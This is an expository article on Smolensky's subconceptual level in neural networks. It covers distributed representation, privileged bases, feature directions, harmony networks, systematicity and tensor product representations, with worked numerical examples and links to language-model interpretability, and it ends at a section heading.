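# The subconceptual level in neural networks: reading distributed representations between neurons and concepts

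## What does it mean to read a network between its neurons and its concepts?

The subconceptual level is a level of description for neural networks, finer than the concepts people think with and coarser than the workings of nerve cells. The term comes from Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Connectionism is the school of cognitive science that models thought with networks of simple numerical elements. Someone who turns "go" into "went" has at most two words in mind, but David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 connectionist model of the same task used a very large number of small phonetic properties, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky held that an exact account of intuitive thought has to use variables this fine-grained.

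Large language models are also neural networks, and researchers who study their insides face a similar choice of level. They can examine single neurons, look for familiar concepts, or look for something in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field as reverse engineering what networks compute into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Smolensky wrote about models of the human mind, while today's researchers mostly write about machines, so evidence for a claim about one does not automatically support a claim about the other.

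### Units, weights and activation vectors

A neural network consists of many simple processing elements, which connectionists call units and AI researchers usually call neurons. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a strength called its weight. A unit contributes its activation times the connection's weight to its neighbour, so an activation of 3 contributes 6 through a weight of 2 and −6 through a weight of −2. In the most common design, the receiving unit adds up these contributions and passes the total through a non-linear activation function. One popular choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

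To run the network, a user sets the activations of the input units to encode a word or an image. Activity passes along the connections to the output units, whose activations encode the answer. The units in between are called hidden units, and modern networks arrange them in layers. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are correct. Smolensky noted that training never specifies what the hidden units should represent, because they stand for neither the input nor the output. So even the people who built a network have to find out after training what its hidden units represent.

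The activations of a group of units at one moment form a list of numbers called the activation vector. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Two units give a point on a plane. A layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which we can't picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed one, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A local code is easy to read because the network's connections have the same structure as the knowledge it contains. The argument for a distributed code is that it does useful things without extra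 mechanisms.

In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" includes many of the same units, these changes also make the network more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't change the gorilla unit's connections, so the designer has to add another process to get the same generalization.

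The network can also correct an overgeneralization if one part of the pattern is the same for all apes and the rest differs between species. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the onion knowledge from the shared part and leave it attached to the part specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues called the properties that individual active units stand for "microfeatures". Any subset of them can define a type, so one animal can be both an ape and a pet.

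They also admitted that the two codes are hard to distinguish. In many local networks, activity spreads from a concept's unit to the units of related concepts, so many units are active for one concept there too. The remaining difference is that a local network has one particular unit for the concept, to which it is easy to attach a name, for instance. In a distributed network, which has no such unit, an observer has to work out which patterns to look for.

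### One state, different variables

If two hidden units have activations 3 and 1, the obvious description of their state is the pair (3, 1), but we can also read it along other directions in the plane. We read a vector along a direction of length one by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The reading along (1, 1)/√2 is (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, and the reading along (1, −1)/√2 is (3 − 1)/√2, about 1.41.

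These two numbers contain the same information as the original pair, because multiplying each by its direction and adding the results gives (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). Along the axes, the state reads as "A is at 3, B is at 1", while along the other directions it reads as "together they are high, and A is somewhat ahead". Sound engineers make the same change when they store a stereo recording as a sum and a difference instead of left and right channels.

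A later part of the network can work equally well with either description. If the next unit, before any activation function, takes its input from A with weight 2 and from B with weight 0, it receives 6. In the new variables the weights become √2 and √2, and the unit receives √2 × 2.83 + √2 × 1.41, which is 4 + 2, again 6. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general point about word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words. Applying any reversible linear transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the model identical, though its axes are totally different. The numbers alone are therefore no reason to prefer one set of variables. According to *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), a single neuron in a network with no non-linear activation functions could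 represent any arbitrary feature while the outputs stayed the same.

Activation functions make the choice of axes matter, because they act on particular axes. Suppose the totals arriving at A and B are 3 and −1. Applying a ReLU to each unit gives (3, 0). Applying it to the sum and difference readings instead leaves the state at (3, −1), because those readings, 1.41 and 2.83, are both positive. When a network's design singles out its axes like this, Elhage and colleagues say it has a privileged basis, which they regard as a minimal condition for asking what a single neuron means. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers that apply an activation function to each unit have a privileged basis. The residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, has none by design.

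Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function is what makes the unit axes special. He trained small networks to reproduce pictures from a hidden layer, using activation functions that worked along directions other than the unit axes. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. After training, the activation vectors clustered along these directions or opposite to them, and showed no alignment with the units. The networks were small and Bird deliberately removed other possible influences, so the result shows that the activation function can cause alignment, but not how much of the alignment in a large model it explains.

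Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers that had the same design but started training from different random weights. Their units matched better before a random rotation of the axes than after it, and the match declined gradually as the rotation grew. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which random directions were just as interpretable as single neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the axes of the residual stream carry somewhat more information about the chosen targets than random directions do, although no activation function operates on them. The same paper points out that an axis can carry more information than its neighbours without standing for any one thing. So units are better than arbitrary directions in some networks, but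 this does not show that they are the right variables.

Most interpretability researchers look for feature directions instead: directions in activation space along which the network is thought to encode one property each. On this view an activation vector is a sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x says how strongly that feature is present. If the directions stand at right angles and have length one, the readings described above recover the x values exactly. Networks may also pack in more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then the readings are only approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, counts the idea that features are linear directions among hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven.

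The formula does not determine which directions to choose. Elhage and colleagues want "cat" and "car" to count as features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look to them like mixtures. Arithmetically, this is the same exchange as with A and B, so the choice requires a criterion beyond the arithmetic. They considered several definitions of a feature, including properties that people can understand and properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but declined to commit to any.

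### Two senses of "between"

A variable can lie between neurons and concepts in two senses. It can represent something finer than a concept, or we can describe it more abstractly than a neuron, for example as a pattern across many neurons. People who talk about this level often have both senses in mind, but a variable can fit one without fitting the other.

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that detect curves. People sorting photographs of dogs don't consciously think about small curves at particular angles, so these variables are finer than the concepts of the task. But each is a single neuron, so describing it doesn't require abstracting away from neurons. In word embeddings, by contrast, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction, which generally runs across many dimensions. This direction is more abstract than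 any one unit, but it represents an everyday concept.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, took a vision network's vector for a picture of a pink ball, subtracted its vector for a picture of a ball, and added the difference to its vector for an elephant. The result was close to the vector for a pink elephant. This is some evidence for a "pink" direction spread over many units, though it is only one example. Pink is an ordinary concept, so the example isn't evidence for anything subconceptual. Finding a direction, even a clean one, doesn't settle whether its meaning is finer than a concept.

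The word "neuron" is also ambiguous. Smolensky meant a brain cell, and he placed the activity of an artificial unit above the neural level because the unit ignores so much about real neurons, such as where they sit, how their branches combine signals, and the discrete pulses they send over distance. A curve-detecting unit is therefore above neurons and below concepts in his usage, but in current usage the unit itself is the neuron, so it is only below concepts. The subconceptual level seemed to him fairly close to concepts in what its variables mean, partly because modellers borrowed their features from existing theories such as phonetics. It seemed closer to the brain in how it processes those variables, by arithmetic over many elements at once.

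"Finer than a concept" means finer than the concepts people consciously use for a particular task, and those vary by task and by person. A child doesn't think about roundedness in order to say "went", but a phonetician annotating a recording may. The same variable can therefore be subconceptual in an account of speaking and conceptual in an account of phonetics. Anyone who calls a feature subconceptual should specify the task and who is doing it.

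### Finding variables and changing them

Researchers often use three tools to search for such variables. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a chosen label from activation vectors, to learn whether the vectors contain information about that label. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate variables that nobody named beforehand by learning a large dictionary of elements and rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal variable to test whether the output depends on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the neutral word "features" for the dictionary elements, rather than "concepts", because some may correspond to whole propositions or to other properties of the system.

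Units A and B show why a probe cannot replace an intervention. A probe could read B's activation perfectly, but the next unit takes its input from A with weight 2 and from B with weight 0, so setting B to zero leaves that input at 6. Setting the difference reading to zero instead moves the state from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and reduces the input to 4. An intervention tests the variable that the researcher chose, so the problem of choosing directions remains.

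Researchers have altered parts of networks to study them for as long as they have debated the subconceptual level. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg damaged parts of NETtalk, their 1986 network for turning text into speech, to see how its performance suffered. Smolensky valued such "ablation" studies as clues to how complex networks degrade in general. Researchers today can alter a direction in activation space as well as a single unit. They measure a feature, scale it up or down, and add it back to the activations.

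We can use these tools to ask whether trained networks contain variables finer than concepts. If they do, we still need to find out whether the networks use these variables or merely contain them, and whether anything similar happens in a human mind. We also need to ask how useful an explanation in terms of these variables is to someone who wants to predict or correct what a network does, since they are, by definition, not variables that people ordinarily think in.

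## What did Smolensky claim about the subconceptual level?

Smolensky claimed that the exact account of intuitive thought lies at the subconceptual level, and that an account in terms of everyday concepts can only approximate it. In the 1988 article he worked out what connectionists would have to believe if their models are theories of the mind, but he did not try to prove the claim. He expected a substantial test to be at least a decade away, and thought it "far from clear" that such models had enough computational power for high-level tasks. He set out his argument in numbered hypotheses, some of which he stated only to reject.

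### Following rules and having a skill

Smolensky's argument starts with knowledge that people write down, such as the laws of physics or the rules of an organization. Many people need access to it, they have to agree on what follows from it, and beginners must be able to use it. Step-by-step instructions in ordinary language suit these purposes well. A student who solves a physics problem by going through memorized rules one at a time works much like a conventional computer running a program. Smolensky called the system that carries out such rules in a person the conscious rule interpreter. The rules contain the concepts people consciously use to think about the task, so he placed them at the conceptual level.

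Most human behaviour isn't like this. People see, walk, speak their own language and have hunches about chess positions without consulting rules, at least as far as they can tell. Smolensky attributed this behaviour to a second system, the intuitive processor. He thought of the two systems as virtual machines, in the sense that one computer program can run on top of another. He proposed that a single network could underlie both, so they needn't be separate parts of the brain.

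According to Smolensky, cognitive science had traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, only unconsciously. He called this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis (4). It combines a claim about form (4a), that intuition consists of applying rules in sequence, with a claim about meaning (4b), that the symbols in those rules refer to essentially the same concepts people use when they think about the task consciously. On this view, a physics expert who sees the answer at once is running a faster version of the student's procedure.

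Smolensky reported that connectionists had given up on (4) because programs built on it seemed too brittle to model human expertise, because writing out something like common sense as rules was impractical, and because it had taught researchers almost nothing about how the brain represents knowledge. These complaints are about what the hypothesis had achieved by 1988. They don't show that unconscious rules are impossible, and Smolensky explicitly declined to argue that they are.

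### Why simple operations need finer meanings

Smolensky replaced (4a) with the connectionist dynamical system hypothesis (8a). Under this hypothesis, the state of the intuitive processor at any moment is its activation vector. A differential equation determines how the activations change, given their current values and the weights between units. The weights are the system's knowledge, and a second equation changes them during learning. The system's state moves through activation space along a path that depends on the weights, without a list of instructions to carry out.

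This leaves open what the numbers mean. The simplest answer is that each unit means roughly what a word means, which Smolensky called the conceptual unit hypothesis (9). He rejected it, calling (8a) and (9) "an infertile couple". If units stand for words, a weight can record how strongly two concepts are associated. Such associations may be enough to model how long people take to name a word, but Smolensky argued that they could never suffice for answering questions or judging grammar.

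"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" illustrate the difficulty. If a network has one unit each for "dog", "man" and "bit", both sentences activate the same three units, so later parts of the network have no way to determine who bit whom. A conventional program avoids this problem by building a structure that records who did what, and by using operations that take the structure apart.

Smolensky said that symbolic programs combine simple meanings with complex operations. Each symbol stands for one concept, and the program may do nearly anything with it. The units of a connectionist network can only do simple arithmetic on their inputs, so for the system to do anything complicated, the complexity has to be in what the numbers represent. He therefore replaced (4b) with the subconceptual unit hypothesis (8b), that conscious concepts have distributed representations and individual units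 don't have the meanings of conscious concepts.

This is a good argument against combining word-like units with simple arithmetic, but it doesn't establish (8b) by itself. One alternative is to keep the word-like units and make each one more powerful. Smolensky acknowledged that connectionists at Rochester did this, with units resembling small computers running a few lines of code. Another is to add units for "dog as biter", "man as biter" and every other combination, which solves the problem but needs a great many units.

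Hinton and colleagues had already worked out how expensive such dedicated units are in a simpler case, that of recording the position of a point. A designer can divide the space into small zones and give each its own unit, so that one active unit shows where the point is. Alternatively, the zones can be large and overlap, so that each point turns on many units and only the combination identifies it. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the set of active units changes as the point moves a fixed distance. In a space of k dimensions, with n zones of radius r, they found that

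accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹.

In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, although each unit is less specific. They called this coarse coding. It fails when many points are present at once, because a large zone then contains several of them and its unit can't separate them. But where it works, its accuracy is an engineering reason for units not to correspond one to one with the things they represent.

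Coarse coding also helps explain what "finer" means here. A subconceptual feature is a smaller piece of meaning than a concept, so it usually applies to more things. For example, many more words contain a rounded vowel than contain "go". Each feature is therefore less informative on its own, and it takes many features together to specify a concept.

### "Complete, formal, and precise"

The third part of Smolensky's proposal, the subconceptual level hypothesis (8c), is that complete, formal, and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts may be incomplete because it covers only some aspects of the process, informal because it describes complicated behaviour qualitatively, or imprecise because it holds only approximately or under an idealization such as unlimited time. Smolensky considered such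 descriptions useful and expected psychologists to continue using them. He denied only that they could generally be complete, formal, and precise at once.

This is because a model's equations specify how individual units interact, not how patterns do, so laws about concepts have to be derived from the laws about units. The derivation works perfectly in a linear network, where each unit adds up its weighted inputs. Smolensky noted that the laws for patterns then have exactly the same form as the laws for units. But linear networks can't compute very much, and the derivation breaks down in non-linear ones.

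Suppose the pattern for one concept sends a total input of 2 to a unit, and the pattern for another sends −3. If the unit is linear, its value is 2 for the first pattern, −3 for the second and −1 for both together, so an observer can predict the joint effect by adding the separate effects. If the unit applies a ReLU, its value is 2 for the first pattern and 0 for the second, but 0 for both together, even though the separate values add up to 2. The observer then needs the total inputs to the unit to predict the joint effect. Smolensky thought that laws about concepts would still hold approximately in many networks, because their units add inputs linearly before applying the non-linear function. How closely the laws hold depends on the network.

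A conventional computer can simulate any such network, and a network can simulate a computer, so one might object that the dispute is only about words. Smolensky replied that it is about what the variables in the exact account stand for. When a computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights instead of concepts, which contradicts (4b). But if the network only implements a symbolic program that already describes behaviour exactly in terms of concepts, then (8c) is false. Smolensky accepted that this would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme.

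Hinton and colleagues had already expressed the ideas behind (8b) and (8c), but they drew a milder conclusion. In their account of memory, weights stand for plausible "microinferences" from one microfeature to another. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Psychological Processes* (1986), trace the word "microfeatures" to a 1981 work by Hinton. Hinton and colleagues warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to semantic networks, which link concepts in a web, or to production systems, which consist of if-then rules. They preferred to see distributed representations as a way of implementing these schemes, with some useful extra properties. But they suspected that the higher-level schemes captured only the coarse features of the underlying mechanism, and Smolensky made this suspicion central to his theory.

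### Quantum and classical mechanics

Smolensky held, in thesis (15), that explaining behavior at the subconceptual level involves a semantic shift, a change in what the parts of the explanation are about. The parts of a conventional game-playing program generate moves, evaluate them and so on, so they are all still about the game. To explain a player's intuitive move, he thought, one has to go down to units that don't stand for moves or threats at all. Physicists make the same kind of shift when they explain heat by the motion of molecules that are not themselves hot.

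His favourite comparison for the two levels was with quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics describes a thrown ball very well but fails for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics covers both cases and explains why the classical laws work for the ball. Similarly, symbolic models of the mind would be good approximations in some circumstances, and a subconceptual theory should identify those circumstances and explain why the models work there. An ordinary computer is different because a program in a high-level language and its translation into machine code both describe the computation exactly.

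Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, had already tabulated where he expected exact descriptions to be available. He imagined a brain performing some task, a connectionist model of the process, and a symbolic program for it:

| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist model | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | unknown | rough approximation | exact |
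| Conceptual, for conscious rules | unknown | good approximation | exact |
| Subconceptual | good approximation | exact | not needed |
| Neural | exact | not needed | not needed |

The comparison with physics illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. Physicists had both theories and could calculate where they agree, whereas Smolensky had a few small models. He described the match between a connectionist model and the brain as a goal for future research, and said even a rough match would be consistent with his view.

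Smolensky claimed that concepts describe the use of conscious rules better than they describe intuition. A network that understands language could store a rule as a pattern of activity. When the situation matches the "if" part of the rule, the network's memory restores the rest of the pattern, and the network carries out the "then" part. The network applies one rule at a time, so a conventional program describes the process well. Each use of a rule is also practice, and ordinary learning gradually builds weights that lead directly from the situation to the action, until the network produces the answer before it has retrieved the first rule. This account of how a novice's rules become an expert's intuition remained a sketch because most connectionist models of the time used no stored rules.

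### Closer to concepts or closer to neurons?

Thesis (11) places the subconceptual level between the neural and conceptual levels. To support his judgement that it is nearer to the neural level in how its variables interact, Smolensky compared connectionist models with the cerebral cortex. In both systems, the state consists of many continuous quantities that change continuously in time. These quantities interact in complicated ways that differ from place to place, and the adjustable strengths of the interactions hold the system's knowledge. Smolensky also found many differences between the models and the cortex, although symbolic programs have even less in common with the brain. He couldn't say what a unit's activation corresponds to. It might be the voltage at a neuron's cell body, the neuron's average firing rate, or the average rate of a whole population.

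The subconceptual level was close to concepts in meaning partly because researchers knew very little about how the brain represents language. Smolensky expected that better mathematics might reveal features further from familiar concepts. He also saw networks moving away from biology. Backpropagation, which trains a network by passing error signals backwards through it to adjust its weights, had been very successful, although nobody knew of a counterpart in the brain. Thesis (11) therefore describes the models of 1988 as much as any permanent feature of minds.

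Smolensky used the subconceptual level mainly to answer critics who dismissed connectionist models as unrealistic neuroscience. He replied that the models weren't meant to describe neurons, and that a realistic neural model wasn't feasible in most areas of thought anyway. Neuroscientists had plenty of data about how the brain is built but very little about how its activity develops over time. He compared them to someone trying to model the solar system with detailed data on the planets' coloured bands but without Newton's laws.

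### Verbs

The clearest example of subconceptual features is the past-tense model in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. Rumelhart and McClelland built it to explain a well-known sequence in children's speech. At first, children use only a few past tenses and usually get them right. These typically include "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went", of which only two are regular. Later they learn many regular verbs, start to say "comed" or "camed", and readily produce "ricked" as the past tense of an invented verb, "rick". Finally, they return to the correct irregular forms. The middle stage looks much as if the child has learned the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely.

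The model has a group of input units for the sound of the verb's root and a group of output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit covers three neighbouring sounds and stands for one property of each. For example, one unit stands for a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it. The network represents a whole word by turning on many of these units. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all the weights start at zero.

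An output unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold θ. It then turns on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − θ)/T)),

where T sets how random the response is. With T = 1, a total exactly at the threshold gives a probability of one half, and a total 2 above it gives about 0.88. In training, the network receives a root and the correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the learning procedure slightly raises the weights from all active input units and lowers the threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the procedure does the opposite. The network contains no unit or instruction for "add -ed".

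Even so, *Psychological Processes* records that the model makes mistakes like "goed" during training. Smolensky explained that modest weights are enough to produce "went" while the network has learned only a few verbs. Once it has learned many regular verbs, strong weights push the output towards "-ed", and the old weights for "went" are too weak to overcome them. The network then has to develop further weights that cancel the "-ed" specifically for "go". We should expect a child to lose "went" while learning other verbs if the knowledge is in weights that many verbs share, but not if "the past tense of go is went" is a separate rule in memory.

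These features are finer than the concepts of the task, but Rumelhart and McClelland chose them, and the network had no hidden units in which it could develop others. The model shows that a system with subconceptual variables can behave as if it followed a rule, which was their main point. It doesn't show that learning produces such variables, or that children have them. The argument with defenders of linguistic rules went on for decades. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and found it unclear who had won, though many areas of language research had adopted the model's core ideas.

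### Rooms

A second model shows how a network can have a concept without a unit for it. Smolensky and his colleagues asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as "has-ceiling", "has-window" and "contains-toilet". They built a network with one unit for each feature and calculated the weights from statistics of the answers. The network had no unit for "kitchen", "bathroom" or "office". When the researchers held the ceiling and oven units on, the network settled into a state that also included a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer.

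The network does this by seeking a state in which the active features fit together as well as possible. Smolensky called the measure of fit harmony. In its simplest form, it is

H = Σ w · a · a,

where the sum runs over all pairs of units, w is the weight between the two units in a pair, and the two a's are their activations. If activations are either 1 or 0, each pair contributes its weight when both units are on and nothing otherwise.

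Take an invented network with only three features. The weight between oven and coffee pot is +2, between oven and bathtub −3, and between coffee pot and bathtub −2. With the oven fixed on, there are four possible states:

| Active features | Harmony |
|---|---|
| oven | 0 |
| oven, coffee pot | 2 |
| oven, bathtub | −3 |
| oven, coffee pot, bathtub | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 |

H peaks at 2, when only the oven and coffee pot units are on. The network can find this peak without comparing all the states. The coffee pot unit receives +2 from the oven unit and turns on, while the bathtub unit receives only negative input and stays off. The network has only climbed to a peak, though we might describe this as recognizing a kitchen and inferring a coffee pot.

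If we fix both the oven and the bathtub on, the coffee pot receives +2 from the oven and −2 from the bathtub. Harmony is −3 whether the coffee pot is on or off, so the weights no longer support inferring one. Adding the bathtub has removed a conclusion that the oven alone supported. Smolensky called weights soft constraints because each one counts for or against a conclusion, but the outcome depends on all of them together.

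Psychologists had used "schema" to mean a set of expectations people have about a kind of room or event. In the room model, the nearest thing to a schema is the shape of the harmony landscape around a peak. For example, a bathroom without a bathtub has distinctly lower harmony than the typical bathroom. Smolensky called such schemata informal, approximate and perhaps even metaphorical descriptions of a process that can be described exactly only in terms of its units and weights.

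The features are a weak point because "has-ceiling" is an ordinary concept, and people who think about kitchens may well think consciously about ovens. The concept "kitchen" is a pattern over many units, as (8b) requires, but the units have the kind of meaning that (8b) rules out. *Psychological Processes* acknowledges that in nearly all of that volume's models, each unit generally stands for a particular conceptual object or feature, or a combination of features. Smolensky made a similar admission about another illustration, an imagined pattern for a cup of coffee, though he thought its features were low-level enough to make the point.

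### Circuits

Smolensky and Mary Riley used a circuit model to examine how soft constraints relate to hard laws. The model predicts changes in one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. A second set, the "knowledge atoms", represents combinations of these changes that the laws of physics allow. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so if the resistance goes up while the current stays the same, the voltage must go up. One atom could represent that combination, but no atom would represent the same changes in resistance and current with a falling voltage. Many such atoms together represent Ohm's law.

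The units change their values hundreds of times, with randomness that decreases as the network settles. If the problem has exactly one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, the network is mathematically certain to find that answer. Under these conditions, Ohm's law describes the model's answers perfectly. With too little time, the network makes more mistakes. With contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if its answer violates Ohm's law. Smolensky compared the network to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions.

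This illustrates well what (8c) means by "precise". The laws exactly describe only ideal performance, and the description that also covers the mistakes is about units and weights. But the model offers little support for (8b). Its designers built in the allowed combinations by hand, so it isn't surprising that its best answers obey the laws. A physics student could also easily name what its features are about.

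### Three ways to find the features

Hypothesis (8b) states that units don't have the meanings of conscious concepts, but it doesn't specify what they mean instead. Smolensky regarded working this out as one of the main problems for the theory to solve. A network tends to treat items with similar vectors in similar ways, so the modeller's choice of features for the units to represent largely determines how the model generalizes and greatly affects what it predicts.

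He described three ways to make the choice less arbitrary. The first is to borrow features from an existing theory, as the past-tense model borrowed from phonetics. This was common practice, but it made connectionists dependent on the theories they hoped to improve on, and the way they adapted the features was usually somewhat ad hoc. Smolensky wanted to adapt them using principles based on how networks compute. Otherwise, the idea that the mind is a network would contribute nothing to the study of what it represents.

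The second way is to train a network with hidden units and analyse what those units come to represent. The designer then doesn't have to choose the internal features, and if different networks used similar ones, researchers might find general principles behind them. But the features that help a network with a task may not be the ones people use.

The third way is to calibrate the model to people's behaviour. Smolensky's example was multidimensional scaling, which takes judgements of how similar things are and assigns each thing a point in space, so that similar things lie close together. If people find apples and pears alike and both quite unlike hammers, the points for apples and pears will be near each other and the point for hammers will be far from both. He hoped for a version that included a connectionist model of how people make such judgements, so that researchers could calculate the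 vectors from human data.

However, similarity judgements of this kind can't show which directions are the features, because rotating all the points together changes their coordinates but not the ordinary distances between them. Smolensky reported at best modest success with all three approaches, and wrote that the theory's ultimate success depended on solving the mathematical problems they raise.

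## Do network vectors contain symbolic structure?

If a concept is a pattern over many units, we need a way to find that pattern inside a larger one. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested getting the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky worked through this suggestion in 1988 and concluded that the subtraction finds a part of the pattern, but that the part doesn't behave quite like a symbol.

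### Coffee in a cup

Smolensky imagined a network with units for features such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Subtracting the features of an empty cup from those of a cup of coffee removes the container and its handle. The remaining features describe coffee only as it exists in a cup: a hot brown liquid that smells burnt, touches porcelain, and has a flat top and curved sides.

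The division into coffee and cup is approximate because some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, depend on both. The pattern left for coffee also depends on the example we start with. Subtracting a can without coffee from a can with coffee, or doing the same with a tree or a man, would leave a different pattern each time. A can of ground coffee, for instance, has no liquid surface. Smolensky thought these patterns would share a family resemblance that would let them play much of the role of a symbol. Later units respond to the shared features, so the network treats coffee similarly in a cup and in a can.

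In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, and its context consists of the other symbols around it. In Smolensky's network, the context changes the coffee pattern itself. If the pattern were fixed, we would have

(cup with coffee) − (cup) = (can with coffee) − (can),

and he expected this equation to fail in general. It came close to holding in Klindt and colleagues' example of the pink elephant. How much a constituent varies with its context is therefore something to measure in each network.

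### John loves the girl

Even if each word had a fixed pattern, adding the patterns wouldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because the sum is the same in either order. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a general argument against connectionism on facts of this kind. They observed that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity.

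Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might well lack systematicity. They could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary isn't systematic, since people can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but knowledge of sentences is, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is too. They were even prepared to bet that animals are systematic, so that an animal able to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the reverse.

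They argued that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other. If each thought were indivisible, understanding one would have no more to do with understanding the other than understanding "rabbit" has to do with understanding "tree". They concluded that mental representations have internal structure, as sentences do, and that the mind's architecture is therefore not a connectionist network.

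Finer features don't help with this problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that theorists with no interest in networks had long analysed speech sounds, visual scenes and word meanings into features, so the existence of subconceptual features doesn't favour either side. They also considered combined features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient", which resemble the "dog as biter" units described earlier. But if "John-agent" is a basic feature, it is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", and a network might have "John-agent" without "John-patient", or the reverse.

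The argument assumes that thought is systematic, which some critics denied. Brian McLaughlin defended this premise in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Smolensky took the challenge seriously but replied that the argument works only against networks in which single units stand for concepts. A distributed pattern has parts, as the coffee example shows, but he still had to find parts that encode position.

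### Binding a word to its position

His solution was the tensor product representation (TPR), which he introduced in 1987 and published at length in 1990. It assigns a vector to each element of a structure, called a filler, and to each position, called a role. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector and arrange the products in a grid. We then add the grids for all the filler-role pairs.

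Suppose cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), ignoring the verb. Binding cats to subject gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Binding dogs to object gives a grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Adding the two grids gives "cats chase dogs" the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), while "dogs chase cats" has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The two sentences have different representations, although they use the same four vectors.

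These numbers make the structure easy to see because each row belongs to one word. The method works just as well if the words share their units. Let cats = (1, 1) and dogs = (1, −1), and keep the same roles:

| Pattern | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| dogs as object | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **cats chase dogs** | **2, 0** | **0, 2** |
| dogs as subject | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
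| cats as object | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **dogs chase cats** | **2, 0** | **0, −2** |

Both words now contribute to every cell, and no single cell identifies either of them. But we can recover the subject by multiplying each row by half the subject vector, (½, ½), entry by entry, and adding the results within each row. For "cats chase dogs", the two rows give (1, 1), the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats", they give (1, −1), the vector for dogs. We can recover the object in the same way, using half the object vector. This operation is called unbinding, and a network can do it with ordinary weights because it only involves multiplying and adding.

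Unbinding is exact when no role vector is a combination of the others. If we add a verb role with the vector (1, 0), which is halfway between subject and object, reading out the subject of "cats chase dogs" gives "cats" plus half of "chase". Still, Haley and Smolensky found in 2020 that unbinding can remain highly accurate even when the role vectors aren't independent.

A TPR also avoids the problem with features like "John-agent". A network with a separate feature for each of 1,000 nouns in each of 10 roles needs 10,000 unrelated vectors, whereas a TPR needs only 1,010 and a single rule for combining them. The same rule gives the vector for the reversed sentence, using the same word and role vectors. TPRs are more like ordinary symbols than the coffee pattern was, because the filler for "coffee" is the same in every structure and combining coffee with cup adds no extra features.

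### Can a component of a sum cause anything?

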